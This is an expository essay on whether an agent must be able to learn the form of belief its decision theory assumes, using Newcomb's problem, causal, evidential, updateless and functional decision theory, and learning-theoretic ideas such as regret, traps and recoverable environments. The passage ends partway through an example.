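# Must an Agent Be Able to Learn the Kind of Beliefs Its Decision Theory Assumes?

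## The question and the background it needs

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose when it is unsure what its choices will bring about. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person but sometimes a computer program. Most decision theories specify what an agent should do given its beliefs and desires. They don't explain how the agent got those beliefs.

That omission may matter to which theory is right. If agents have to get their beliefs from experience, and no experience could teach some kinds of belief, then a theory that assumes such beliefs may give advice that no agent is ever in a position to follow. But it may also be reasonable for a decision theory to leave the origin of beliefs for others to explain.

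The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes normative decision theory as a minimal account of rationality, which deliberately leaves aside which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable. It deals mostly with coherence. The orthodox rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is calculated by multiplying the value to the agent of each possible outcome (its utility) by its probability and adding up the results.

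In the encyclopedia's example, a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. To find out how much she likes Bangkok, we can offer her a lottery ticket that sends her to Cardiff with some probability and to Amsterdam otherwise, and adjust the probability until she is indifferent between the ticket and Bangkok. If that happens when the probability of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok scores 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. Frank Ramsey had this idea in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern built a theory on it in 1944. The procedure measures the traveller's desires well, but she never has to learn the probability because it is printed on the ticket.

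### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, divides decision theorists more sharply than any other puzzle. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, a non-profit that works on the safety of advanced AI), retold it in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. A being called Omega is so good at prediction that it can simulate the player. Omega sets out two boxes and lets the player take either the first box alone or both. The second box holds $1,000. Before the game began, Omega predicted the player's choice. It put $1,000,000 in the first box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that the player would take both.

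| | Omega predicted "first box only" | Omega predicted "both boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes the first box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Player takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, taking both boxes pays exactly $1,000 more than taking one. Omega has already made its prediction and either filled the box or left it empty, and nothing the player does now can change that, so the player should take both.

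The argument for taking one box is that people who do so end up richer. If Omega always predicts correctly, one-boxers get $1,000,000 and two-boxers get $1,000. One-boxers can still do better on average when Omega is sometimes wrong. If it is right 90% of the time, whichever choice the player makes, one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers average $101,000. The two averages are equal only when Omega's accuracy falls to 50.05%, barely better than a coin flip.

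Both arguments use the same facts and arithmetic, but they differ over a counterfactual, a claim about what would happen if the agent made some choice, whether or not it does. In causal decision theory, "If I took both boxes, I would get..." means that the contents stay as they are and only the choice varies, so its adherents take both boxes. In evidential decision theory, the choice counts as evidence about what Omega predicted, so the likely contents vary with it, and the theory favours taking one box. Kosoy objects that evidential decision theory goes wrong in other problems with predictors. Updateless decision theory, in which the agent picks a whole plan rather than a single act, was an attempt to do well in all such problems.

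Either way, the player already knows how reliable Omega is. Nothing in the story covers how the player found out.

### Where the debate began

In *Formalising decision theory is hard*, a short post on LessWrong, an online forum that carries much of the literature on these problems, Finnveden (2019) explained why he had become less satisfied with the state of the field. He was still confident that a well-known MIRI paper on functional decision theory, which is closely related to updateless decision theory, gets Newcomb's problem and similar problems right, and he used to think that the rest was just formalism. But he had come to see each named theory as a cluster of attempts at a formal theory, and it was unclear how far those attempts agreed. He also wrote that nobody had a good account of logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would follow if a given computation had a different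 output, and that the toy problems were far simpler than anything agents might meet.

Kosoy replied with a comment that she labelled a "heterodox opinion". In her view, MIRI and academic philosophers both go wrong before they reach the formalism, by assuming that learning a model of the world can be separated from choosing with it. They set learning aside, assume a particular shape for the model, and argue about how to choose. Kosoy held that the two problems can't be separated, because the "type signature" of a model (roughly, its form as opposed to its content) is "only meaningful if it comes with an algorithm for how to learn" it. In Newcomb's problem, her example, the agent decides on the assumption that Omega behaves in a certain way, and she wanted to know where that assumption came from.

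Abram Demski, another researcher on decision theory, replied that he very much agreed that learning shouldn't be decoupled from decision theory. The two still spent most of the thread discussing which problems a learning agent could handle. In his first reply, Demski was hopeful that a learning-theoretic solution exists for the hardest problems, those about cooperation between agents, but admitted that he didn't yet know what it was.

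Later in 2019, Demski gave his own version in an essay, *The Credit Assignment Problem*, which asks how an agent can use feedback to improve its strategy when it can't tell which of its actions earned the reward. He wrote that he wanted to "scrap classical ('static') decision theory" and move to a "learning-theoretic" view. He was criticising agents that have a respectable theory of learning in a component labelled "epistemics", but make decisions with a separate component that learns nothing. One example is AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable model of its environment. Demski objected that one can say very little in favour of the resulting behaviour, except that it is optimal according to the beliefs the epistemics component produces. He labelled the essay "slightly crazy" and described this part of it as intuitive and conjectural.

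A commenter then asked Demski what "learning-theoretic" meant and how results from learning theory would carry over to decision theory. The commenter noted that in learning theory the learner usually sees its losses or rewards, whereas in decision theory an agent may care about parts of the universe that it will never observe. Demski replied that rationality should be about how an agent adjusts its position, not only about the ideal position it would end up in. Kosoy, answering separately, allowed that some parts of an agent's beliefs may come from its starting assumptions and never be open to learning, but said that at least the *form* of the beliefs should be compatible with learning.

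### Learning, with two levers

In statistics, a bandit is a gambling machine with several levers, each with its own unknown chance of paying. Suppose a bandit has two levers, left and right, and each pull pays either $1 or nothing. In each round, the agent takes an action (pulling a lever) and receives an observation (whether the machine pays). The *history* is the record of actions and observations so far.

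A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every history. Policies are large even for tiny games. There is 1 empty history before the first round, 4 possible histories after one round, 16 after two and 64 after three, so a policy for a four-round game has 85 entries. Some of those entries cover histories that following the policy would never produce. For example, a policy that opens with the left lever still includes what to do after opening with the right.

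The agent also needs some idea of what the machine might be like. Its *hypothesis class* is the set of candidate descriptions among which it learns. Suppose it has just two candidates:

- "Left is good": the left lever pays 80% of the time and the right lever 20%.
- "Right is good": the right lever pays 80% of the time and the left lever 20%.

The *prior* is the probability that the agent gives each hypothesis before it has seen anything, here one half each. After each pull it updates by Bayes' rule, which for these numbers comes down to multiplying or dividing the odds by four. Let its policy be to pull whichever lever is more likely to be the good one, and the left lever in a tie. Four rounds might go like this:

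| Round | Action | Observation | Probability of "right is good" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | nothing | 0.80 |
| 2 | right | $1 | 0.94 |
| 3 | right | $1 | 0.98 |
| 4 | right | nothing | 0.94 |

How well did it do? Suppose that the right lever really is the good one. An agent that knew this from the start would pull right every time and expect $3.20 over four rounds. This agent collected $2. Half of the $1.20 gap is the price of the wrong pull in round 1, and the other half is plain bad luck. *Regret* averages the luck away. Write V(π, h, T) for the total reward that policy π earns on average over T rounds if hypothesis h is true, and V\*(h, T) for the most that any policy could earn on average if h is true. Then

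Regret(π, h, T) = V\*(h, T) − V(π, h, T).

Each pull of the wrong lever costs 60 cents on average, so an agent that always pulls left when right is good has a regret of $0.60 × T, and its average regret per round never falls. The policy in the table does much better because its probabilities move towards the truth. If right is good, it makes about 2.2 wrong pulls on average, however long the game lasts, so its total regret never exceeds $1.33. If left is good, the limit is $0.33, because ties go to left. Over a thousand rounds, its average regret is at most about a seventh of a cent per round.

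A *learnable class* is a hypothesis class for which one policy achieves this kind of result across the board. Formally, the class H is learnable if there is a policy π such that

for every h in H, Regret(π, h, T) / T → 0 as T → ∞.

The order of the words matters because a single policy has to work under both hypotheses. "Always pull left" has zero regret under one and "always pull right" has zero regret under the other, but an agent that doesn't know which hypothesis is true can't tell which of these policies to follow.

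Even a small class of hypotheses can be unlearnable. One example has two hypotheses about the lever machine. Under the first, opening with the left lever jams the machine permanently, while opening with the right makes it pay $1 every round from then on. Under the second, the levers' effects are swapped. If the agent opens with the left lever with probability q, its average regret is q dollars per round under the first hypothesis and 1 − q under the second, so under at least one of them it loses an average of at least 50 cents a round forever. Learning theorists call such a mistake a trap. In the discussion under Finnveden's post, Kosoy granted that traps can ruin a learning agent permanently and treated them as a separate problem.

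Kosoy also prefers a slightly different limit. She gives later rewards less weight, using a discount factor below 1, and studies what happens as that factor approaches 1, instead of counting all rounds equally and letting their number grow. She prefers this because an agent that cares mostly about the next thousand years gains little from doing well a million years from now. The two versions agree for the bandit but can differ for an impatient agent. She and Demski disagreed at some length about what such an agent should do when it faces a predictor.

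All of this assumes *realizability*, which means that the true environment is in the agent's hypothesis class. Suppose instead that the machine alternates, with the left lever paying $1 in odd rounds and the right lever paying $1 in even rounds. The agent pulls left first, gets $1, and shifts towards "left is good". It pulls left again, gets nothing, and returns to an even split. It breaks the tie by pulling left, and the cycle repeats. The agent never pulls the right lever and averages 50 cents a round, when alternating would earn a dollar. More experience doesn't help, because neither of its two hypotheses allows for alternation.

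Kosoy said on AXRP that when a Bayesian agent's prior includes the true hypothesis, there are theorems guaranteeing that its predictions converge to what actually happens. When the prior doesn't include it, those guarantees no longer hold without a strong assumption about the environment, such as that it settles into a stable statistical pattern. She also argued that predictors like Omega always put an agent in the second situation. An agent must be able to work with every hypothesis it holds, so it is more complex than any of them. An environment that contains a full simulation of the agent is therefore too complex to be one of its hypotheses.

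### Form and content

A street plan and an underground map can both be maps of London. If two street plans differ on whether an alley is a dead end, walking down the alley will settle which is right. An underground map can't show whether the alley is a dead end, however carefully it is drawn, because its format includes only stations and lines.

A *type signature* is the form in this sense. The term comes from programming, where a function's type signature states what kinds of things it takes in and returns. The essay *Wittgenstein and ML parameters vs architecture* gives the example of a neural network that takes in two photographs of children, each as a list of n numbers, and returns one number, the log-odds that the children are siblings. Its signature is "two lists of n numbers in, one number out." Networks with the same signature can be built differently inside and can disagree about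 every pair of children.

Beliefs have a form too. In the bandit, the form was a probability for each of two fixed hypotheses, and 0.94 was the content of one particular belief. No probabilities for those two hypotheses could have expressed the belief that the levers alternate. The rival theories in the dispute over Newcomb's problem need beliefs of quite different forms. Causal decision theory needs a diagram of causes, evidential decision theory needs a joint probability distribution over actions and outcomes, and updateless decision theory needs something more like a computer program, inside which the agent looks for copies of itself.

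## What a belief is in causal, evidential and updateless decision theory

Causal, evidential and updateless decision theory share a rule. Each recommends the choice with the highest expected utility, which Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write as

EU(a) = Σₒ P(a ↪ o) × U(o).

U(o) is the utility of outcome o, and P(a ↪ o) is how likely that outcome would be if the agent took action a. The theories interpret the hooked arrow differently. To calculate P(a ↪ o), an agent starts with a model of the world and alters the model to show how things would be if it took action a. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the theories differ only in what kind of model the agent starts with and how the agent alters it.

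Newcomb's problem is small enough that we can write out the model each theory needs. We assume that Omega is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the player makes, and we measure utility in dollars.

### Evidential decision theory: a joint distribution

A joint distribution gives a probability to every combination of action and outcome. Suppose the player thinks she is as likely to take one box as two. Her joint distribution is then:

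| | First box full | First box empty |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the first box only | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| She takes both boxes | 0.005 | 0.495 |

An evidential decision theorist evaluates an action by conditioning on it, which means keeping only the row for that action and rescaling it so that its entries add up to 1. She picks the action a with the highest value of

E[U | A = a] = Σₒ P(o | A = a) × U(o).

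Rescaling the top row gives a 99% chance that the first box is full, so taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Rescaling the bottom row gives a 1% chance, so taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. She therefore takes one box.

The even split between the rows made no difference. If she had thought herself 90% likely to take one box, the entries would have been 0.891 and 0.009 in the top row and 0.001 and 0.099 in the bottom row, and both rows would rescale to the same numbers as before. But if she is certain of what she will do, one row contains only zeros, and rescaling it means dividing zero by zero, which is undefined. Yudkowsky and Soares deal with this by leaving out actions of probability zero. The awkward result is that a player who is certain whether she will take one box or both does what she expects to do, whatever she knows about Omega.

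So the joint distribution must give nonzero probability to actions that the agent will not take. This is a strange requirement for an agent that can follow the calculation above, because by the end it knows that it will take one box. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the formula doesn't explain how an agent could arrive at consistent probabilities for its own actions.

The probabilities must also be the player's own. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) distinguishes between the accuracy that an outside observer would calculate from past games and the accuracy that the player should expect given everything she knows, including about herself. He makes it a condition of Newcomb's problem that the two agree, because they can differ. Suppose Omega merely detects each player's first inclination, half the players lean each way, and 99% of them act on their inclination. An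 observer would find Omega right 99% of the time about both one-boxers and two-boxers. But a player who knows how Omega works, and notices that she leans towards taking one box, can be sure that the first box is full whatever she does next, so even an evidential decision theorist in her position would take both boxes.

### Causal decision theory: a diagram with arrows

Now suppose there is no predictor. Instead, an attendant waits for the player to announce her choice, then puts $1,000,000 in the first box if she chose only that box and leaves it empty if she chose both. He gets this wrong 1% of the time. The player's joint distribution is the same as in the table above, but her choice now affects whether the box contains the million, which it doesn't in Newcomb's problem. Causal and evidential decision theorists agree that she should take one box here. The table doesn't show whether her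 choice has this effect, so causal decision theory needs a belief that contains more than the joint distribution.

The extra part is a causal diagram, a set of variables with arrows that run from causes to effects. In the formulation that Yudkowsky and Soares take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the belief is a pair (P, G), where P is a probability distribution over the variables and G is the diagram. In the diagram for Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from the player's disposition to her action and another from her disposition to Omega's prediction, but none runs from the action to the prediction. The prediction determines whether the first box is full, and the box's contents and the player's action determine the payoff.

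A causal decision theorist evaluates an action by intervening on it, an operation that Pearl writes as do(A = a). She deletes every arrow that points into the action, sets the action to a, and recalculates only what lies downstream. She picks the a with the highest value of

E[U | do(A = a)] = Σₒ P(o | do(A = a)) × U(o).

Here, only the payoff lies downstream. Let p be the player's credence (her degree of belief) that the first box is full. The intervention leaves p alone, so taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000. Taking both is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which comes to p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. The difference is $1,000 for every value of p:

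| Credence that the first box is full | Taking one box | Taking both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| 0.50 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $991,000 |

The two evidential values, $990,000 and $11,000, are in different rows of this table. An evidential decision theorist uses a different row for each action, while a causal decision theorist uses the same row for both. With the attendant, the action affects the contents of the box, so the causal decision theorist also uses a different row for each action and gets the evidential values.

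Some causal decision theorists don't use diagrams. In the philosopher David Lewis's version, the agent has credences in "dependency hypotheses", which are claims about how outcomes depend on what she does. Newcomb's problem has two such hypotheses, that the first box is full whatever she does and that it is empty whatever she does. Neal quotes Lewis insisting that the agent use her unconditional credences in these hypotheses, not her credences given the action. Her credence that the box is full would be 99% given one action and 1% given the other, so using conditional credences would give the same answer as evidential decision theory.

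Either way, the agent must have beliefs about causal dependence that go beyond how often things occur together. The diagram also needs a single variable for the agent's action. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, point out that a sufficiently accurate description of a computer agent would be about transistors, and somebody would have to decide which part of it counts as "the action". They think this is often possible but may be very difficult for an agent that spreads itself across several machines.

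### Updateless and functional decision theory: a map or a program

Omega bases its prediction on how the player makes decisions, and the player chooses only afterwards. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, represents this in a causal diagram with an arrow from the player's decision theory to Omega's prediction. He then takes the position of a policy-maker who can get a whole population to follow one theory. With these sums of money, the population does better with evidential than with causal decision theory if switching to the causal theory would raise the chance of a "both boxes" prediction by more than 0.1 percentage points. If Omega remains 99% accurate when people change theories, the switch raises that chance by 98 points.

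An updateless agent makes a similar comparison among its own policies. Its belief is a map that takes in a policy and returns a probability distribution over histories. Write μ_π for the distribution that the map returns for policy π. The agent chooses the π with the highest value of

Σₓ μ_π(x) × U(x),

where x runs over histories. In Newcomb's problem the player sees nothing before choosing, so she has just two policies, leaving aside those that randomise. For "take one box", the map returns a 99% chance of a history in which she gets $1,000,000 and a 1% chance of one in which she gets nothing. For "take both boxes", it returns a 1% chance of $1,001,000 and a 99% chance of $1,000. The values are $990,000 and $11,000, the same as the evidential ones. But the map includes no probability that the player will adopt either policy, so she never has to divide by zero.

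The two theories come apart when the player sees something first. In a variant with transparent boxes, Omega fills the first box if it predicts that the player would take only that box on seeing it full. She now has four policies:

| If she sees the first box full | If she sees it empty | Value of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Take it alone | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take it alone | Take it alone | $990,000 |
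| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take it alone | $10,010 |

An evidential decision theorist who sees a full box conditions on what she sees as well as on her action. She therefore compares $1,000,000 with $1,001,000 and takes both boxes, as does a causal decision theorist. Omega will usually have foreseen this, so neither will often see a full box. An updateless agent picks the policy in the first row and follows it even when it can see the million. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) shows that to do this, an agent must both choose a rule for acting instead of an act and stop conditioning on what it has seen.

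The map has to cover every policy, including those the agent will never adopt. The agent could derive this map from a program. Soares and Fallenstein trace updateless decision theory to an idea that Wei Dai and Eliezer Yudkowsky had independently, that an agent should imagine choosing differently by imagining its decision algorithm returning a different answer wherever in the world that algorithm runs. In one of their two formal versions of the theory, the belief is a program, World, that computes how everything turns out and contains the agent's own program, Player.

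Their example is a game between two copies of the same agent, but Newcomb's problem works the same way if Omega simulates the player perfectly. World then runs Player once to fill the boxes and again to make the choice. The agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome and each action, it looks for a mathematical proof that if Player returns that action, World returns that outcome. It takes the first action for which it finds a proof. It finds no proof for $1,001,000, because a player who takes both boxes also takes both in Omega's simulation. It then finds a proof that taking one box yields $1,000,000, so it takes one box. The agent doesn't need to be told where in World its copies are, since any such proof must account for all of them.

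A search for proofs is little use when Omega is right only 99% of the time. For such cases Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory goes back to diagrams, and adds a variable F for the output of the agent's decision function. Arrows lead from F to the player's action and to Omega's prediction. The agent picks the a with the highest value of

E[U | do(F = a)].

Setting F to "one box" makes the first box 99% likely to be full, and setting F to "both boxes" makes that box 1% likely to be full, so the expected values are again $990,000 and $11,000.

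F is an odd thing to intervene on because, if the agent is a deterministic program, its output for a given input is a mathematical fact, like 6,288 + 1,048 = 7,336. To evaluate an option it will reject, the agent needs beliefs about what else would be different if that fact were false. Ordinary logic doesn't help, because it lets you derive anything from a falsehood.

Soares and Fallenstein show how this can go wrong with a program that always returns "Low", when "Medium" would earn more and "High" would earn the most. If the proof search is used to find this program's best action, the search may select "Medium". The program provably never returns "Medium", so there is a valid proof that if it did, it would earn the top payoff. The error disappears when the search analyses its own choice, but they still find it troubling.

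*On Functional Decision Theory*, by a philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, raises a related difficulty. Someone who supposes that F has a different output presumably remains certain of the axioms of arithmetic, which imply that F has no such output. She would then be certain of both the axioms and something they rule out, so her degrees of belief would violate the laws of probability.

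This is how the four theories handle the original problem, in which the player can't see into the first box:

| Theory | Form of the belief | What the agent does with it | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Joint distribution over actions and outcomes | Conditions on the action | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Causal | Probabilities and a causal diagram | Intervenes on the action | p × $1,000,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
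| Updateless | Map from policies to distributions over histories | Feeds in a policy | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Functional | Probabilities and a diagram that includes the decision function | Intervenes on the function's output | $990,000 | $11,000 |

The story is the same in every row, and only the object that encodes it differs.

### First-person and third-person hypotheses

A *third-person* hypothesis describes the whole world from outside, with the agent as one part of it, just as the story of Newcomb's problem describes the player. It doesn't take the agent's choice as an input, so the agent can only condition on what it does. A *first-person* hypothesis takes the agent's action or policy as an input.

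Hypotheses also differ in how they treat time. A *static* hypothesis is about entire histories at once. A *dynamic* hypothesis has a starting point and a rule for getting from each moment to the next. That makes four forms, with these signatures:

| | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|
| Third-person | Δ(world histories) | Δ(states), and states → Δ(states) |
| First-person | policies → Δ(histories of actions and observations) | Δ(states), and states × actions → Δ(observations × states) |

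Here Δ(X) means a probability distribution over X, and the arrow means a function from one thing to another.

An evidential decision theorist's joint distribution is third-person and static, because it assigns probabilities to her action as it does to everything else. An updateless agent's map is also static, but first-person. The bandit with two levers was first-person and dynamic, with a state (which lever is good) and an observation from each pull. World, the program that contains the agent, is third-person, and it is dynamic if we follow it step by step. The causal diagram is harder to classify, because it describes the world in the third person, but deleting the arrows into the action leaves a place for the agent's choice.

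An agent can often translate one form of hypothesis into another. It can turn a third-person static hypothesis into a first-person one by conditioning on having each policy in turn and reading off what it would do and see. This works only if the agent can tell, from a description of the world, which policy is its own. It can turn a dynamic hypothesis into a static one by running the rule forward from the start.

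A belief in the static form can't always be converted to the dynamic form. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the player sees whether the first box is full before she acts. Her map gives a 99% chance of a full box under some policies and a 1% chance under others. An environment like the bandit responds only to actions, and she hasn't acted yet, so the chance of a full box would have to be the same under every policy. The problem fits the dynamic form only if the state includes the player's policy. An agent whose hypotheses leave its policy out of the state in effect assumes that nothing in its environment responds to what it *would* do.

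This doesn't arise in the original problem, because the player sees nothing until she has chosen. As long as she doesn't randomise, a bandit-like hypothesis can represent Omega, but the same hypothesis also represents the attendant.

### Could one belief serve every theory?

The dispute may seem to be about how to *suppose* an action rather than about the form of beliefs. Two people can agree about everything in Newcomb's problem, including when Omega filled the box and what causes what, and still disagree about what to do, because one treats an action as a piece of news and the other treats it as an intervention. Yudkowsky and Soares quote a similar view from the philosopher James Joyce, who held that causal and evidential decision theory agree on how to value prospects and disagree only about the "epistemic perspective" from which to evaluate actions. The referee thought that functional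 decision theory, too, is best understood as a proposal about what to suppose. On this reading, a player considering one box should suppose that functional decision theory recommends one box, rather than that she takes one box.

MacDermott and colleagues show that a single belief about the world can serve evidential, causal and functional decision theory in Newcomb's problem. Their diagram has separate variables for the player's decision and for the rule that produces it, and the rule also influences Omega's prediction. The player conditions on the decision to get the evidential answer, intervenes on the decision to get the causal answer, and intervenes on the rule to get the functional answer.

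She can do this only because the diagram contains everything the three calculations need. Evidential decision theory, as MacDermott and colleagues note, requires only the statistical associations, so she can still get the evidential answer if we remove the arrows. But her belief then fits Omega and the attendant equally well, and causal decision theory recommends two boxes in one case and one box in the other. The objection is right that people who disagree about Newcomb's problem needn't disagree about any fact in it. But the form of their beliefs still matters, because supposing an action is an operation on a belief, and the belief must contain the information that operation uses.

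A theorem in *Subjective Causality* (2024) suggests that the arrows belong to the agent's beliefs and not just to the theorist's apparatus. If an agent's preferences among actions satisfy certain axioms, we can represent the agent as maximising expected utility relative to a causal model with probabilities and utilities attached. In some cases, only one causal model fits. We could then work out the agent's arrows from its preferences, much as we can use Ramsey's method to work out how much a traveller likes Bangkok from her choices between tickets.

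The theories also differ in which beliefs an agent has to get right. When Sjölander compares them, he assumes only that each agent's model is accurate in the part its theory uses. An evidential agent needs to know how people who take an action fare on average, while a causal agent needs to know how people would fare on average if someone made everyone take it. An agent could easily be right about the first average and wrong about the second.

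The shared diagram is no longer enough when an agent plays against its double. Suppose two players run the same program, and each must cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. A causal decision theorist's diagram has an arrow from the shared source code to each player's policy but none between the policies. Changing her policy therefore leaves her double's unchanged, so she defects. A functional decision theorist draws an arrow from her own policy to her double's, because she regards both as outputs of one function, so she cooperates. MacDermott and colleagues use two diagrams for this game because the theories disagree about what counts as a cause. A belief that both theorists could use would have to contain both sets of arrows.

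## The argument that the assumed kind of belief must be learnable

Once somebody has told us the story of Newcomb's problem, it is easy to write down the player's beliefs in whatever form a theory needs. Kosoy's complaint is that a real player would have to get those beliefs some other way. She made her case in forum comments and never laid it out formally, but it comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

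1. Every decision theory assumes that an agent's beliefs have a certain form.
2. Real agents must get their beliefs from somewhere.
3. A form of belief means something only together with a way of learning beliefs of that form.
4. So if agents can't learn beliefs of the form that a decision theory assumes, it isn't a theory for real agents.

In the discussion under Finnveden's post, Kosoy put the point about origins more strongly: "Realistic agents have to learn everything they know." This can't be literally true of Bayesian agents, which need a prior before they can learn anything. She later conceded that some parts of a belief may come from the prior so long as its form is compatible with learning, which resolves the problem.

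The two-lever bandit shows how much she conceded. Suppose we add a third hypothesis, on which the right lever is good for a million rounds and then the levers swap. This hypothesis and "right is good" predict the same results for the first million rounds, so the odds between them stay at their prior value. An agent that plays for a thousand rounds will never find out which is true, but one that plays for more than a million could, so there is nothing wrong with the form of the belief.

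Two separate reasons support the conclusion. The first is practical, since an agent can't use a belief that it has no way of getting. The second is about meaning. Before training, the neural network that compares photographs of children already has its type signature, but the number it returns isn't the log-odds of anything. Training ties that number to whether the children are siblings. Similarly, Kosoy thinks that calling a model a "causal network" tells us little until we know how an agent would learn one.

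The claim about meaning is more contentious than the practical one. Someone could copy the trained network's settings into a new network, which would return log-odds without having learned anything. At most, then, a belief's meaning requires that learning took place somewhere, not that the agent did it. Kosoy may not need the claim, because the practical point leads to much the same conclusion.

### What "learnable" could mean

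There are at least three things that we could demand when we ask for beliefs to be learnable:

- Evidence: some possible experience would make the agent more confident of one belief of this form and less confident of another.
- Identification: with enough experience, the agent would settle on the true belief.
- Performance: with enough experience, the agent would do as well as if it had known the true belief all along. This is what defines a learnable class.

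Each demand is usually harder to meet than the one before, although an agent can sometimes perform well without identifying the truth. For example, if the hypotheses are "left pays 80% of the time and right 20%" and "left pays 80% of the time and right 10%", an agent that always pulls left has zero regret under both but never discovers which is true.

An agent can also identify the truth and still perform badly. In the machine that jams permanently if the player pulls the wrong lever first, the player knows by the second round which lever was wrong, but if she pulled it, the machine has jammed and she can't use what she learned.

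Kosoy criticizes other decision theories for the form of their beliefs, so she can't base her criticism on poor performance, which may be due to the particular hypotheses in the class. The ordinary bandit and the jamming machine have hypotheses of exactly the same form, yet only the ordinary bandit's class is learnable.

The demand for evidence is closer to what she needs, but it is too easy to meet as it stands. Almost any form of belief would pass if it were enough for one observation to shift one belief a little. The demand has to apply to the features of the belief that the theory uses to choose. For a causal decision theorist, these include the arrows that distinguish Omega from the attendant. Can she learn from experience which diagram is right? Kosoy raises a similar doubt about counterfactual mugging, a problem in which Omega's behaviour depends on what the player would have done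 in a situation that didn't arise.

For her own proposals, however, Kosoy does need performance, because she judges a learning agent by the payoff to which it converges.

Economists use "learnable" in a different sense. *Learnability and Models of Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2018) is about an analyst who tries to infer a person's preferences from their choices. The preferences are learnable if, with enough data, the analyst will probably end up approximately right. This depends on whether there is a limit to the number of choices for which the model can fit every possible pattern. Without such a limit, the model can fit whatever the person chooses, and the analyst learns little from the data.

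Expected utility passes this test, and the data required grow in proportion to the number of possible states of the world. Max-min expected utility, in which a person holds several probability distributions and rates each option by its lowest expected utility across them, passes with two states but fails with three or more. Kosoy's later theory uses a worst-case rule of this kind, but the failure doesn't limit what an agent can learn about its environment, because the test concerns what an onlooker can learn about the agent.

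### Traps, and environments that forgive mistakes

An agent that starts out ignorant will make mistakes, so it can learn to perform well only if it can recover from them in its environment. The jamming machine has a trap, which makes recovery impossible. To what extent must an environment allow recovery?

Ryabko and Hutter (2006), in *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence*, gave a sufficient condition for a single policy to achieve the best possible long-run average reward in every environment in a class. This is the demand for performance, apart from technical details about how to take the average. In their setting, each observation and reward may depend in any way on everything the agent has done and seen, and partly on chance.

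They explain their condition with two people. Person A has acted badly for k rounds, and then realises what environment she is in and how to act in it. Person B has acted perfectly from the beginning. The environment is *value-stable* if A can catch up with B at a cost that grows more slowly than k. More exactly, after any history of k rounds, A must have a policy for which

P(R_B − R_A > d(k, ε) + nε | history) ≤ φ(n, ε).

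R_A is what A collects over the next n rounds, and R_B is what B can expect to collect over the same rounds. The shortfall allowed for catching up is d, and d(k, ε)/k must tend to zero as k grows. The other terms allow for chance, which may leave A further behind than d, but the probability of this must shrink fast enough as n grows that φ has a finite sum over all n. The same φ must work for every history.

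Ryabko and Hutter proved that for any countable class of value-stable environments, some policy achieves the best long-run average reward in every environment in the class. A class is countable if we can put its members in a numbered list. The class of all computable probability distributions is countable, so requiring countability is a mild restriction for agents that are computer programs.

In *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, Ryabko and Hutter (2008) added a weaker condition, recoverability. An environment is *recoverable* if an agent can still achieve the best long-run average reward after any finite history, however long recovery takes. For any countable class of recoverable environments, there is a policy whose average reward repeatedly comes as close as we like to the best, though it may drop in between.

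We can see the difference by changing how long the machine stays jammed. Suppose the good lever pays $1 every round, and pulling the bad lever in round k jams the machine for a time, during which neither lever does anything.

| How long the jam lasts | Recoverable? | Value-stable? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 rounds | Yes | Yes |
| About √k rounds | Yes | Yes |
| k rounds | Yes | No |
| Forever | No | No |

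If the jam lasts √k rounds, a mistake in round 10,000 costs about $100, which is 1% of what the agent could have earned so far. If it lasts k rounds, the mistake costs $10,000, and the agent's average falls by half before it recovers.

The policy in the proof works by testing optimistic hypotheses. If nothing happens by chance, the agent goes through its list as follows:

1. It adopts the first hypothesis that fits its history and plays the best policy for that hypothesis until its average reward is close to what the hypothesis predicts.
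2. It then tries the first hypothesis on which it could earn more, and plays the best policy for that one.
3. If the higher reward doesn't come, it rejects the optimistic hypothesis and tries the next one. If the reward does come, it goes back to the adopted hypothesis and repeats the comparison with a smaller margin of error. Eventually the history contradicts one of the two.
4. If the history contradicts the adopted hypothesis, the agent adopts the next one that still fits.

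The agent adopts the true hypothesis after changing hypotheses finitely many times. It keeps testing optimistic alternatives forever, but value-stability keeps the reward lost to those tests small relative to the elapsed time. When the environment is partly random, an unlucky run doesn't rule out a hypothesis, so the agent compares how well each hypothesis predicts the history with how well a weighted mixture of all of them does.

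Ryabko and Hutter use another two-lever machine to show that the cost of catching up must grow more slowly than k. The safe lever always pays $1. On one hypothesis, the other lever never pays. For each whole number s, there is also a hypothesis on which the other lever starts paying $2 once the agent has pulled the safe lever at least s times and has pulled the other lever more times in a row than it has pulled the safe lever in total.

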